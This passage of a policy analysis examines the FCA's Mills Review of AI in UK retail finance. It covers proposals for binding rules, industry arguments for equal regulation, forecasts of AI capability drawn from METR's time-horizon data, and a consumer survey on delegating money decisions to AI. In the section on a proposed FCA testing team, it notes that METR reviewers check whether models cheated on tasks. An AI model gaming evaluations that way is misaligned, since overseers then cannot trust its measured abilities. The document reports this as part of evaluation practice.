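The wider dangers, such as trading agents that all sell together, the collapse of a supplier on which many banks depend, and personalised prices that leave some households uninsured, remain predictions. The Bank judged in April that advanced AI did not yet pose a systemic risk. Critics can fairly reply that the authorities have not been collecting all the evidence they need. Rusu argued only in October that reports of major incidents should cover significant AI failures and near misses. Until firms report such events consistently, the low number of recorded harms may be due to weak reporting as much as good control.

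### Protections beyond guidance

Someone who agrees with the Committee's criticism might want stronger protections than the Committee did, such as binding rules on AI, a right to deal with a human, and liability for the companies that develop the models. None of Mills's seven recommendations would directly create any of these.

Binding rules would help most where a firm's incentives conflict with its customers' interests. An insurer gains from a pricing model that identifies people who will not shop around, and an example of good practice gives it a fairly weak reason to stop. The Consumer Duty already requires fair value, so the FCA could act against that insurer today. With a specific rule, the FCA would not have to argue in each case about what fairness means.

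British data protection law already provides part of a right to a human. It lets people seek human intervention in significant decisions that a firm makes solely by automated means, including many loan refusals. The protection is weaker when an employee approves the software's recommendation after a few seconds, because the customer can rarely find out how carefully the employee considered it. The right also does not help someone who follows a chatbot's suggestion, because the customer has made the decision herself. A broader right, such as a right to speak to a competent person before a bank closes an account, would cover cases the present law misses. It would also cost banks money, some of which they might recover from all their customers.

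Liability for developers would address a different gap. A customer misled by a bank's chatbot can complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes for free. Someone misled by a general-purpose tool has no such route. British product liability law offers little help because it covers injury and property damage but not purely financial loss. Making developers liable for every poor answer could lead them to block all questions about money, which would hurt people who cannot afford an adviser. Limiting liability to tools that companies promote for financial decisions would reduce that risk.

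### Would AI-specific rules date quickly?

The FCA avoids writing rules for AI because it expects they would soon be out of date. Breeden makes a similar argument for the Bank, citing the pace of change as a reason for flexible rules about outcomes. The FCA's critics should concede that its approach also has a practical advantage, since guidance is easy to revise. The FCA updated its page of examples on 1 December, six weeks after publishing it, whereas a change to its rules would normally need a consultation.

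The argument that rules will soon be outdated is convincing for technical rules, but much less so for rules that give people rights. A 2022 regulation on how banks should test credit-scoring models might have been no use for an agent that reads emails and moves money. But a rule that lets customers who are refused credit have a person reconsider the decision doesn't mention any technology, and would make as much sense in 2035 as it would have in 1995.

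The Consumer Duty is a binding rule, and the FCA maintains that its existing rules can cover AI, according to Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance*. The law firm suggests that the Duty could lead firms to tell customers when they use AI and to check that their systems do not discriminate against vulnerable people. If the FCA wants those results, it could require them outright in a sentence or two, without specifying any kind of model.

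## The case for clearer guidance and equal rules, made by financial firms

Most financial firms want the FCA to keep its present framework and explain how it applies to AI, rather than add such requirements. They also want action on AI companies that offer similar help with money without following the same rules. Firms have an obvious commercial interest in this, but they also have to make the rules work.

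### What firms do with AI now

The broadest recent evidence comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Between October 2025 and January 2026, the Centre surveyed 628 organisations around the world. They included 352 financial firms, of which 203 were fintechs (mostly younger companies built around technology) and 149 were traditional institutions such as banks and insurers. The rest were AI suppliers and regulators.

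Among the financial firms, 81% were adopting AI, including those only running pilots. About 40% had reached the two most advanced stages, scaling and transforming, but only 14% had reached transforming. Fintechs were ahead, with 47% at an advanced stage compared with 30% of traditional institutions.

The 81% and 40% figures that Mills quotes are a poor guide to British banks. More than half of the financial firms surveyed came from emerging and developing economies, and over a third had about 50 employees or fewer. Firms chose whether to take part and assessed their own progress. A firm with no AI to describe had little reason to respond, so the survey probably overstates adoption.

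Firms were most likely to be piloting or using AI to automate internal processes (79%) and for data visualisation and software engineering (75% each). Customer support, at 74%, was the main use that customers would notice. Fewer firms were piloting or using AI for fraud detection (57%) or credit risk modelling (54%). Most firms that had started using AI agents were still piloting them. The Investment Association's *IA comment on The Mills Review* (2026) reports similar uses among fund managers, who use AI in research, operations and dealing with clients.

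In the Cambridge survey, 81% of firms expected agentic AI to arrive in a meaningful form by 2030, and 73% listed greater efficiency among the expected benefits. Mills heard similar forecasts even from firms that had invested little in AI, and some told him they were working out how to build an "AI-native" financial company from scratch.

The firms' job forecasts are less convincing. Only 10% expected AI to bring a net increase in jobs generally, but 36% expected one at their own organisation. Some may be right, since a growing fintech can hire while its rivals shrink, but firms also have reasons not to predict redundancies among their own staff.

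### How a complaint passes from people to software

Complaints handling shows what more autonomy would mean inside a firm. Suppose a customer complains that her bank charged her £25 for a missed payment on a day its app had failed. In a department run by people, a handler reads her message, looks up her account, checks when the app was down, decides whether the bank was at fault and replies to her.

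At first, AI summarises the account, finds the record of the failure and drafts a letter. The handler still sees the evidence and makes the decision.

Next, the software investigates the complaint and proposes a refund, which the handler approves. A handler who used to investigate ten complaints a day might now approve a hundred, with less than five minutes for each. That is long enough to check the refund against the record of the failure. But the handler could easily miss a line where the customer mentions losing her job, which should prompt the bank to ask whether she needs help with her debts.

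In the last stage, the software settles complaints itself and people check a sample afterwards. If it closes 10,000 a month and gets 1% wrong, 100 customers get the wrong answer. A random check of 2% of cases would find about two of them. The bank would do better to focus its checks on rejected complaints and customers who seem vulnerable.

People would still set the largest refund the software could pay without approval, take over disputed or distressing cases, and find out why hundreds of customers were complaining about the same charge. They would also deal with the Financial Ombudsman Service when a customer rejected the bank's answer. Mills expects complex complaints and disputed transactions to keep some human approval or review. He also warns that a person "in the loop" is not enough, and that firms need to specify what the reviewer sees, when the reviewer can step in and how the firm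 records any challenge.

A manager running the second kind of department would want to know whether spending five minutes on each case counts as a reasonable step under the Senior Managers Regime. Neither the Regime nor the Consumer Duty specifies a time per case, and much of the industry's request for clarity concerns such questions.

### Keep the rules and explain them

UK Finance (2026), the trade body for banks, argues that nobody can predict the market well enough to write detailed rules for it, and that the focus on outcomes "remains the right model". The complaints example supports this. A bank could protect customers by hiring more reviewers, improving the software, or automating only simple refunds. A rule that set a minimum time per case would favour hiring more reviewers, even if another method worked better.

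Professional bodies largely agree. In its *FCA Mills Review*, the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries prefers principles to rules but wants Britain to follow global standards, which will be difficult without an international consensus. The CFA Institute, the association of investment professionals, also supports the existing framework. Its *Response to UK FCA Mills Review* (2026) asks the FCA to explain how the Consumer Duty applies to AI and to clarify what senior managers must do about AI that their firms buy from others.

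Firms disagree about how much guidance they want. In the Cambridge survey, 69% of them made clearer guidance a top priority. UK Finance, however, wants the FCA to consider formal guidance only where someone can identify a clear gap or ambiguity specific to AI. Members of TheCityUK, which represents financial and related professional services, are also divided. Its *FCA Review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* draws on interviews with, and submissions from, large banks, investment platforms, insurers and wealth managers. Some of them wanted worked examples of how the rules apply, while others feared that even non-binding examples would become rules in practice.

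That fear looks reasonable, because lawyers are already telling firms to check their AI against the FCA's October examples. A cautious bank might drop a better method because the FCA had not described it. TheCityUK suggests the FCA could reduce this risk by updating its guidance regularly, as Singapore's regulator does.

Some of the uncertainty is about responsibility. Many respondents to the Review said they had little insight into, or control over, the models they bought. Only 18% of the financial firms in the Cambridge survey thought that the regulated institution should carry primary responsibility for AI, compared with 38% of regulators. The firms most often preferred to decide case by case. The survey was global and British firms may think differently, but firms that ask for responsibility to be clarified may also want it to be shared.

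Guidance also does little to help a firm that knows what it should do but has not done it. UK Finance says its members rely on strong governance to manage AI risks, but in the Cambridge survey about two thirds of financial firms were not monitoring their AI for bias. A British lender that did not monitor for bias would struggle to show that its software treated different groups of customers fairly, and it would not need more FCA guidance to know that it should check.

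TheCityUK asks supervisors not to expect "zero defects" and to look at the overall balance of risk and benefit. This is partly fair, since human staff make mistakes too. But their mistakes tend to be scattered, whereas software can make the same mistake with every customer in the same position. Even with an overall error rate of 1%, a bank could wrongly reject nearly every complaint from people who write in poor English. The FCA should ask who the errors affect as well as how many there are.

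### The argument about unequal rules

Firms make a stronger case when they compare themselves with AI companies. Suppose a 58-year-old woman is wondering whether to take £40,000 out of her pension to pay off her mortgage, and asks both her pension provider's chatbot and a general-purpose one.

If the provider's chatbot recommends a course of action based on her circumstances, the provider is giving regulated advice. It must first make sure the recommendation suits her, and it may have to compensate her if it was careless. To avoid this, the provider will probably have its chatbot explain the options, warn her about tax and refer her to an adviser. Under the new targeted support rules, the provider could suggest something designed for people like her, but still not something tailored to her.

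A general-purpose chatbot can ask a customer about her income, health and mortgage rate, and then tell her what to do. Mills calls this "advice-like support", meaning highly personalised help from a frontier model that would count as regulated advice if it fell inside the FCA's regulatory perimeter. Some of it may already be inside, depending on how the legal tests apply, but firms assume that most of it is not. If they are right, the chatbot's maker does not have to check that the answer suits her and has no obligations to her under the Consumer Duty.

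TheCityUK then argues that more people will use chatbots if regulated firms have to fill their apps with warnings, pop-ups and mandatory screens while chatbots just hold a conversation. People in financial trouble may also prefer chatbots because they can ask anonymously. TheCityUK warns of a "dual track" market in which regulated firms are at a permanent disadvantage and many consumers go without protection. It concludes that the FCA should move towards "same service, same regulation".

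The unequal treatment is real, but there is little evidence that customers are moving to unregulated services. The engagement paper asked respondents what share of business might move, and TheCityUK described several ways this could happen without estimating the share. Portfolio Adviser's *‘An essential guiding light for firms’* reports that Fidelity found almost 22% of British retail investors had used generative AI to inform their investment decisions. Many of them may have asked a chatbot about a fund and then bought it from a regulated firm. Few consumers pay for traditional advice, so most people who ask a chatbot about their pension are not taking business from an adviser.

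Regulation can also attract customers. Quilter, a wealth manager, reported that nearly half of consumers would trust AI more with financial decisions if a regulated provider guaranteed its accuracy. The finding is plausible, though Quilter could benefit from giving such a guarantee. Few chatbot companies would want to give one.

UK Finance prefers the phrase "same risk, same regulation", which could lead to different rules for different firms. A pension provider earns fees on a customer's money, so it may want its chatbot to discourage her from withdrawing it. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot has no such conflict of interest if it earns nothing from her decision, but its chatbot may be less accurate about British pension tax. Under this principle, the FCA could be stricter with the provider about conflicts and with the chatbot's maker about accuracy. This is easier to defend than treating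 them identically, although someone would have to measure the risks first.

The FCA could equalise the rules by tightening them for AI companies or by relaxing them for regulated firms. TheCityUK wants some of both, asking for clearer expectations or a code of practice for AI providers, and for the FCA to make sure that warnings in regulated services are proportionate. The FCA can change many of its own disclosure requirements, but extending the perimeter may need legislation, which the FCA seems unwilling to advocate. Relaxing the rules is therefore easier. It could be worthwhile where customers click past warnings without reading them, but it would not give the woman with the pension any more protection when she asked the general-purpose chatbot.

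### Divisions within the industry

New AI rules would cost small firms the most relative to their size. Mills expects these firms to benefit from cheaper AI tools but to pay relatively more for governance, testing and managing suppliers. If an advice firm with £1m of annual revenue spent £50,000 checking an AI system before using it, that would be 5% of its revenue. A bank with annual revenue of £5bn could spend £10m, 200 times as much, and that would be only 0.2%.

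Small firms might therefore gain most from worked examples, which could save them legal fees. A large bank can pay lawyers to interpret a broad principle and may value the freedom it allows more. TheCityUK does not identify which members wanted examples and which feared them, so this is only a likely explanation of the split. "Same service, same regulation" would also affect small companies outside the regulatory perimeter. A start-up with a budgeting chatbot would find authorisation much harder to afford than OpenAI would.

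Investment Week's *FCA's AI review welcomed as opportunity to close 'advice gap'* reports that leaders of wealth and advice businesses welcomed the parts of the Review about reducing the cost of advice. Ben Goss of Dynamic Planner, which sells planning software to advisers, told Portfolio Adviser that AI should work alongside "the human touch". He also wanted the same inputs always to produce the same outputs. Conventional planning software can meet that standard much more easily than a language model, whose answers often vary.

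Investment platforms can reach many customers without an adviser. Marianna Hunt of Fidelity, which runs one, praised targeted support because it would let providers give people clearer nudges at important moments. That could help people who would never pay an adviser, but it could also take away some of the simpler work that advisers rely on. Mills has offered intermediaries some reassurance, saying that the FCA was not looking to ban commission or brokers, according to *AI regulatory framework needs evolution rather than replacing* (Simons, 2026).

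Some in the industry think the Review is late. Brian Byrnes of the savings and investment app Moneybox said that work on the perimeter "cannot wait" and warned that delay would mean acting too late. IFA Magazine's *Consumers at “huge risk” to AI due to regulatory delays* carried a similar warning from industry figures about AI in trading. Moneybox competes with chatbots for people's attention, so it would gain from early action against them. Byrnes may still be right, but this interest helps explain why some firms want the FCA to move quickly on the perimeter and slowly on rules for themselves.

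### Who keeps the savings?

Firms say that customers will share in the benefits of AI. Shanika Amarasekara, chief executive of the Finance & Leasing Association, said that "the prize is enormous" for lenders and that AI could make borrowing simpler and reveal financial difficulties earlier. Mills concedes that firms may keep the efficiency gains instead of passing them on, and respondents to the Review disagreed about which would happen.

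In the Cambridge survey, 40% of respondents said AI had increased their profits and 43% reported no change. Higher profits could come from serving more customers as well as from keeping savings, so these figures do not show whether firms kept the savings from AI. Many firms could not tell either, because 55% of respondents, and 76% of large institutions, found it hard to measure what AI was worth to them.

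AI can lower the cost of providing financial advice without lowering its price. Suppose an adviser charges £2,000 for a retirement plan that takes ten hours, and AI reduces the work to five. She could halve her fee, or keep it and see twice as many clients. Goss expects agents to help advice firms "serve more clients more profitably", which sounds closer to the second option. Twice as many people would then get advice, but they would all still need to be able to afford £2,000.

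Competition, for example from a free or cheap chatbot, could push the fee down. If the FCA made chatbots follow every rule that applies to advisers, their makers might stop them from answering pension questions in Britain, and the adviser would have less reason to cut her price. Equal rules could therefore protect the profits of regulated firms as well as their customers. The FCA can limit this by requiring AI companies to meet the standards that prevent harm, such as accuracy and honesty about commission, without making them copy the whole traditional advice process. It can also use the fair value part of the Consumer Duty to ask a firm whose costs have fallen why its prices have not.

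## How capable AI will be by 2030

A free chatbot will lower the price of a £2,000 retirement plan only if it becomes good enough to replace one. Mills discussed how good AI might become in both the January engagement paper and the July report, but the two discussions read quite differently.

### From "non-human intelligence" to "disruptive uncertainties"

Introducing the FCA's engagement paper, Mills called it "entirely plausible" that AI agents, quantum computing and neuromorphic computing (hardware that imitates the brain) would come into widespread use within ten years. He added that in the same period we "may even encounter forms of non-human intelligence surpassing human reasoning".

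The last possibility became Computer Weekly's headline, *FCA launches review as ‘non-human intelligence’ surpassing human reasoning is plausible*. This is slightly stronger than the original, in which Mills called the agents and the hardware "entirely plausible" but used "may even" for the superior intelligence. He argued that the FCA should prepare for several futures, and wrote a few lines later that change might be more incremental because people's habits and slow institutions can hold back adoption.

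In July, Mills did not assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2030. He grouped it with quantum computing as "disruptive uncertainties", whose timing nobody knows but whose effects would be far-reaching, and wrote that AGI need not "drive the analysis". This is consistent with the January paper, which looked ten years ahead rather than four, but that paper gave AGI more emphasis, raising the possibility on its opening page.

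According to Mills, most definitions of AGI describe systems that can do a wide range of economically valuable mental work, match human abilities broadly, or improve themselves. AI could meet the first of these definitions years before the second, so a forecast of AGI means little unless the forecaster says which definition they are using. Mills avoids this problem by arguing that AI can transform finance without reaching any of these thresholds. He is right, because an agent that could reliably switch people's savings accounts would disrupt the savings market even if it could do nothing else.

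The date still matters to the FCA, because regulation is slow to make and hard to undo. If the FCA writes detailed rules now for agents that manage whole pensions, and such agents don't arrive until 2036, firms will have spent ten years complying with rules for a product that didn't yet exist. But customers may lose money if the agents arrive in 2028 and Parliament is still debating a bill. Mills worries more about acting too late, and warns that AI may be advancing faster than firms and policymakers can respond.

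### Why Mills expects progress to continue

Mills expects AI to keep improving to 2030 and beyond, partly because agents can now finish much longer tasks than they could two years ago. Developers are also building teams of agents that divide up a job and check each other's work.

Using AI has also become much cheaper. Mills cites Stanford's finding that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell 280-fold in about two years. But firms' total spending still appears to be rising, because they use AI for more and harder work and have to monitor it. Training the most advanced models is also getting more expensive.

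He then describes several newer designs that might overcome the weaknesses of today's models:

- Neuro-symbolic systems combine a learned model with explicit rules or formal logic. A lender could use one to show which affordability rule led it to refuse a loan.
- Continual learning lets a model keep updating after its release. A bank's fraud detector could pick up a new scam sooner, but the bank would then be running a model that differed from the one it had tested.
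- World models predict the effects of an action before the system takes it. An agent with a good one might foresee that moving a customer's savings today would leave her short of rent on Friday. Most progress so far has been in areas such as robotics.

Current models invent plausible answers and can answer the same question differently when a customer rewords it. Their accuracy can also drift as products, scams and customers change. Mills therefore wants firms to test models before launch and keep monitoring them afterwards. The newer designs would not remove that need, and continual learning could increase it. To explain a past refusal by a model that keeps learning, a bank would need a record of what the model had learned when it made the decision.

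### Checking the figures on task length

Mills takes his figures on longer tasks from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. METR introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

To calculate it, METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%.

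A 12-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works alone, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. The agent also does not have an even chance of success on every task of that length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

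Mills writes in his main text that the horizon has doubled roughly every seven months, "and faster still more recently". A footnote gives the recent growth, from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or about 7.5 doublings in 23 months. The horizon therefore doubled about every three months, more than twice as fast as the seven-month rate, which is an average since 2019.

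The three-month figure depends heavily on its end point, the 12-hour estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that estimate. The doubling time would be 2.3 months at the top of that range and 3.6 months at the bottom, which is still only about half of seven months.

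One reason for the wide range is a shortage of long tasks. In its January update of the measure, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the trend deserves more trust than any single horizon.

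METR updated the measure again in November, adding much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially and gives the earlier pace as one doubling every four months.

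From 12 hours in February 2026, a horizon that doubles every seven months would reach about two years of one person's work by the end of 2030. One that doubles every 3.6 months would reach more than four centuries. The second figure is a poor basis for planning, since retail finance has no single task that long and the trend may well end first. But over the two years that a new law might take, the horizon would grow 11-fold at the slower rate and 100-fold at the faster one. Mills should have put the recent rate in his main text, where the Board would see it.

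### Why software may not predict finance

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that progress has clearly accelerated since reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warns that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. AI companies can train models to program by automatically rewarding code that works, and can repeat this millions of times. Pension choices are harder to check, because a 45-year-old may not know until she is 70 whether she chose the right fund.

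METR found the same weakness in its November update. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Advising a couple on whether to pay off their mortgage or help their daughter with a deposit is more like these tasks than like fixing a program.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Each comes with full instructions, and the people whose times serve as the human benchmark have only a new contractor's knowledge of the background. A customer asking about her savings may forget to mention a debt, or not realise that it matters, and a good adviser would know to ask. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to fields such as self-driving and operating a computer. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but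 from very different levels.

Parts of finance do resemble software. Reconciling a firm's accounts, comparing fund charges and calculating the tax on a pension withdrawal all have answers that a computer can check, so progress there could be just as fast.

Reliability may be a bigger obstacle than task length. Switching a savings account takes a person perhaps an hour, well within the horizon of current models, but no bank could offer a service that failed half the time. If METR's type of curve held at higher levels of reliability, a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of one hour would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about 11 seconds. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, and a few faulty test questions could distort it. A 99% horizon would be the most useful figure for a payments firm, but METR does not publish one because measuring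 it would require many more tasks.

### The range of forecasts

Mills cites two sets of official scenarios in footnotes. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) describes four, some in which progress stalls and others in which it continues. According to the OECD, further advances depend on more computing power and data, more efficient algorithms, and breakthroughs in areas such as memory and causal reasoning. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), by the Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, describes five, from a slowdown to rapid acceleration. The office designed them so policymakers could test a plan against each one.

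Mills does not run such a test in his chapter on capability, though it would have suited his recommendations well. If AI progress slowed, for instance, the FCA could take its time over standards for AI agents and build them into Open Finance, the planned extension of data sharing beyond bank accounts. Mills prefers that route but admits that Open Finance may mature more slowly than AI, so it might be the wrong choice if AI progress accelerated rapidly.

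Independent forecasters disagree even more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human team without AI. In August, the most bullish of them gave it only an even chance of happening before 2029.

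They changed their minds because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the increase. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. In July, Mills had listed AI that speeds up its own development as a further uncertainty, and warned that even a partial version would leave regulators less time. A partial version now seems to exist in at least one company. But outsiders cannot properly check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

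*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the opposite case by comparing such forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam's numbers imply that OpenAI's agents reached 80% reliability only on research tasks that take a person about 12 minutes.

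This is better evidence about everyday work than any benchmark, but it has problems. Naam tests extrapolations of METR's measure more than METR's actual results. Some of the tasks OpenAI's staff gave to agents may have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Naam also has little data from Anthropic, the company on which the faster forecast is based. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, though four months is a short time to judge a trend.

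Forecasters also change their minds quickly. On 14 January, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By 5 March she thought this was much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

### Recommendation 4: let the FCA test the models

Mills's main response to this uncertainty is to recommend that the FCA consider building a team within the AI Lab to assess AI models and systems used in finance, so that the FCA does not have to rely on what firms and developers tell it. The team would study current models but concentrate on new designs. It would talk to developers early enough to influence their choices, publish what it learned, and expand only if the work proved useful. It would not certify models or repeat the testing that the Lab already offers to firms.

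This is one of the Review's better ideas, because the FCA can measure AI's progress in finance much more easily than predict it. The team could write 200 realistic tasks, such as checking whether an insurance policy covers a particular claim or spotting signs of financial difficulty in a complaint. Experienced staff would do them first, to establish how long each task takes and agree on the correct answers. If the FCA repeated the exercise every quarter, it would soon know whether AI was improving as fast in finance as in software, and how often each model made a serious mistake.

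The work would need more resources than Mills's description suggests. METR runs about 1,000 attempts for each model and usually needs at least one to two weeks, partly because reviewers have to check whether the model cheated. New models come out so often that a small team would have to choose which to test. The team should probably begin with the models customers already use, even though Mills emphasises new designs.

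The FCA can test any public chatbot, but it would need a developer's cooperation to examine an unreleased model, and developers can attach conditions, as Anthropic's redactions show. Mills separately recommends closer links with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The Institute could test general capabilities while the FCA concentrates on finance.

In October, Rusu said the FCA was incorporating six of the recommendations into its current work. Recommendation 4 is probably one of them, since it extends an existing programme. The evaluation of AI Live Testing, due in early 2027, will cover systems that firms have already built. Judging a model before firms adopt it takes a different skill, which the FCA would have to develop.

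### Quantum computers and encryption

Mills also wants firms to prepare for quantum computers, which use quantum mechanics to solve some problems that are too hard for ordinary computers. They might eventually improve fraud detection or the pricing of investments. More seriously, a powerful enough quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects most digital finance.

No such machine exists yet, but criminals can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it later. This is a greater risk for the medical history on a life insurance application, which will still be sensitive in 2040, than for a card number stolen today, which will be useless by then. Mills advises firms to find out where they use vulnerable encryption, make it possible for their systems to switch encryption methods, and plan the move to quantum-resistant standards. The National Cyber Security Centre has proposed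 that organisations be actively migrating by 2031 and finish by 2035.

Being able to switch cryptographic methods quickly would protect a bank whatever broke the old one, including a mathematical weakness that an ordinary computer could exploit. The FCA could ask the largest firms how long an emergency switch would take.

### What would show that the pace is wrong

The pace of progress the Review expects would look too fast if AI kept improving on benchmarks but not in ordinary work. OpenAI's figure of 12 minutes at 80% reliability is a useful baseline for checking this. If it doubled every seven months from October 2026, it would reach about 48 minutes by December 2027, and if it doubled every 3.6 months, about three hours. If it were still near 12 minutes, that would suggest people will need to approve the work of the agents Mills expects by 2030 for much longer than he thinks.

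Evidence from finance would count for more. Mills expects leading firms to have built AI into almost every part of their business by 2030. That forecast would look unlikely if the FCA and Bank of England's surveys in 2028 showed that firms were still mostly piloting AI agents. The cause might be old computer systems or cautious lawyers, though, rather than weak models.

The pace would look too slow if, by 2028, several large banks let agents decide loans or settle disputed payments without a person's approval, with error rates no higher than their staff's. It would look far too slow if Lifland and colleagues were right about 2027. Recommendation 3 asks the FCA to track firms as they gradually give AI more autonomy, and in that case its supervisors might have only months to do so.

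## Whether people will let AI handle their money

AI agents will change retail finance only if customers give them access to their accounts. When Mills began his Review, there was little evidence on whether people would do so, so the FCA commissioned a survey. Yonder's *AI Consumer Research* (2026) reports the results, which are the main evidence for Mills's claim that people are ready to delegate.

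### What Yonder asked

Yonder questioned 5,026 people online between 21 and 29 April 2026. All had a day-to-day bank account, as 98% of UK adults do. Quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, region, housing tenure and internet ability made the sample resemble bank customers as a whole. But everyone on the panel was comfortable filling in surveys online, so the results may overstate enthusiasm a little.

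Each respondent read about one of five imaginary services, in three versions. In the first, the AI looked at the customer's accounts or documents and made recommendations. In the second, it could also act, but had to ask permission each time. In the third, it acted alone within rules the customer had set, and told the customer afterwards. Mills's autonomy spectrum has five levels. Yonder's second level is close to Mills's fourth, where the human approves each action, and Yonder's third is close to Mills's fifth, where the human only observes.

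Yonder then asked how likely people would be to use each version if it were available immediately. For the first version, 36% said they would definitely or probably use it, compared with 30% for the second and 20% for the third. Among people who had already used AI for any purpose, the figures were 48%, 40% and 28%.

Autonomy put some people off, but 52% would not use even the version that only made recommendations. The task also mattered a good deal, as the share of people willing to use each service shows:

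| Service | AI recommends | AI acts with permission | AI acts within set rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing insurance | 46% | 39% | 24% |
| Switching products | 39% | 31% | 21% |
| Borrowing and credit | 35% | 31% | 21% |
| Saving and investing | 34% | 28% | 20% |
| Moving money between accounts | 24% | 21% | 16% |

As many people would let an AI renew or switch their insurance unsupervised as would let one watch their bank accounts and offer suggestions. Perhaps people mind AI seeing their transactions more than they mind it acting for them. When Yonder asked what kept them from using AI for money, 59% said in their top three reasons that they didn't trust what it would do with their data. The next most common reasons, at 42% each, were that they preferred talking to a human and that they felt they could manage without help. Another possible explanation is that renewing insurance is a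 chore, whereas checking a bank balance takes a minute on a phone.

Respondents also rated twelve risks on a seven-point scale, with a score of five or more counted as high concern. 68% were highly concerned about misuse of their data, 67% about being left unprotected if something went wrong, and 65% about a few large companies gaining too much power over people's finances. The average respondent was highly concerned about eight of the twelve, which looks more like general unease than a considered view of each risk. As for benefits, 45% could not identify any from using AI for day-to-day money management.

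People expected worse results the more freedom the AI had. When it only made recommendations, people who expected it to reduce mistakes outnumbered those who expected it to increase them by 20 percentage points. When it acted alone, those expecting more mistakes led by 13 points. Saving time was the best predictor of willingness to use the AI at the first two levels but ranked seventh out of eight at the third, where less stress, fewer mistakes and protection from fraud mattered most. Saving time is therefore probably the wrong benefit for a bank to emphasise when advertising an autonomous agent.

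### Is one adult in five ready to delegate?

Mills writes that one in five adults are already open to AI making decisions for them. The FCA said 11 million people were "likely to use" such AI. Both figures combine the 4% of respondents who said they would definitely use the third version with the 16% who said they probably would. Another 68% said they would not, including 41% who said they definitely would not. If 20% is 11 million people, about 2 million would definitely use the service and more than 22 million definitely would not.

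People can say they would "probably" use an imaginary product without committing to anything. The descriptions did not name a provider or a price, or explain who would bear a loss. Someone who likes the idea of an agent that switches her savings might lose interest on learning that it costs £5 a month, or that she could not recover money it sent to the wrong account. Hypothetical questions can also understate interest, because people find it hard to picture a service they have never used.

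"Making decisions" loosely describes what Yonder tested. The customer set the rules in advance, and in the money-moving example these might have covered only paying bills or reaching a savings goal. The switching agent had more discretion because it could decide when a switch was worthwhile.

Yonder identified 1,114 respondents who used AI at least monthly and trusted it to admit when it did not know something or to avoid misleading them. Of these, 51% would use the autonomous version, compared with 21% of regular users who lacked that trust. The trusting users made up about 22% of the sample but, on these figures, more than half of everyone willing to let AI act alone. They were also more likely to believe they could complain if AI advice went wrong (39%, against 18% of the less trusting users). Much of the demand for autonomous finance therefore comes from people who may overestimate how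 safe it is.

Mills suggests that behaviour could shift quickly as AI improves and firms address people's concerns. He notes that existing AI users are more willing to delegate, and that one focus group member expected to let AI do more once accustomed to it. But people who like AI are more likely to have tried it, so the survey cannot show that using AI makes anyone more willing to delegate. The difference between age groups is a better reason to expect growth. Among people aged 25 to 34, 30% would use the autonomous version, compared with 9% of those aged 65 to 74. However, today's younger adults may become more careful once they have more to lose.

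Other surveys show that people's answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In IFA Magazine's *Industry reacts as FCA publishes Mills Review into impact of AI*, one firm reported that nearly nine in ten under-45s were comfortable using AI to support financial decisions. In Yonder's survey, which described an AI that examined a person's own finances, fewer than half of any age group under 45 would use even the version that only made recommendations. "Support" in the first survey could mean explaining what an ISA is. The same firm found that 42% of savers and investors were comfortable with AI explaining financial concepts, but only 24% with it recommending investments.

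### Four kinds of customer

Mills divides the respondents into four groups, according to how confident they were in using AI and whether they trusted it to admit ignorance or avoid misleading them:

- Optimists (19%) were confident and trusting.
- The cautious (31%) were confident but distrustful.
- The over-reliant (7%) were trusting but lacked confidence.
- Sceptics (43%) lacked both confidence and trust.

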